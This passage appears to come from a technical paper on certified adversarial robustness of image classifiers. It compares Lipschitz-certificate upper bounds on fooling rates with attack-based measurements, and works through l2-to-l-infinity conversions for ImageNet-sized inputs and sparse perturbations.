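For a small subspace, the upper limit can be far too high even if every certificate for the full space is as strong as possible. In the linear example with ε = 1, such certificates give an upper limit of 68%, but the average fooling rate over random 28-dimensional subspaces is 15%. A certificate for V alone needs to consider only how fast the scores can change along directions in V, which gives the exact rate for a linear classifier. For a network, the experimenter can at least restrict the first layer to inputs in V when bounding the Lipschitz constant.

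The two limits are still far apart for the ImageNet models in the AutoAttack comparison. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters and certified images at ℓ2 radii of 36/255 and 1, improving on earlier certified models by 3% and 8%. But a perturbation that changes all 150,528 coordinates by 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of 6.1, and an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 rules out ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 0.66/255. Even if the Wide ResNet had such a certificate for every image, its fooling rate at 4/255 could be anywhere from 39% to 100%. The gap for a certified model may be much narrower at the radii it was trained for, but measuring it requires attacking the same network with the same norm and budget.

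An ℓ2 certificate is more useful when the attacker can change only a few pixel values. Changing k coordinates by at most ε each gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε√k. If the attacker can change 1% of an ImageNet image's coordinates, a certificate of radius 1 covers ℓ∞ budgets up to 6.6/255, ten times the budget it covers when the attacker can change all of them.
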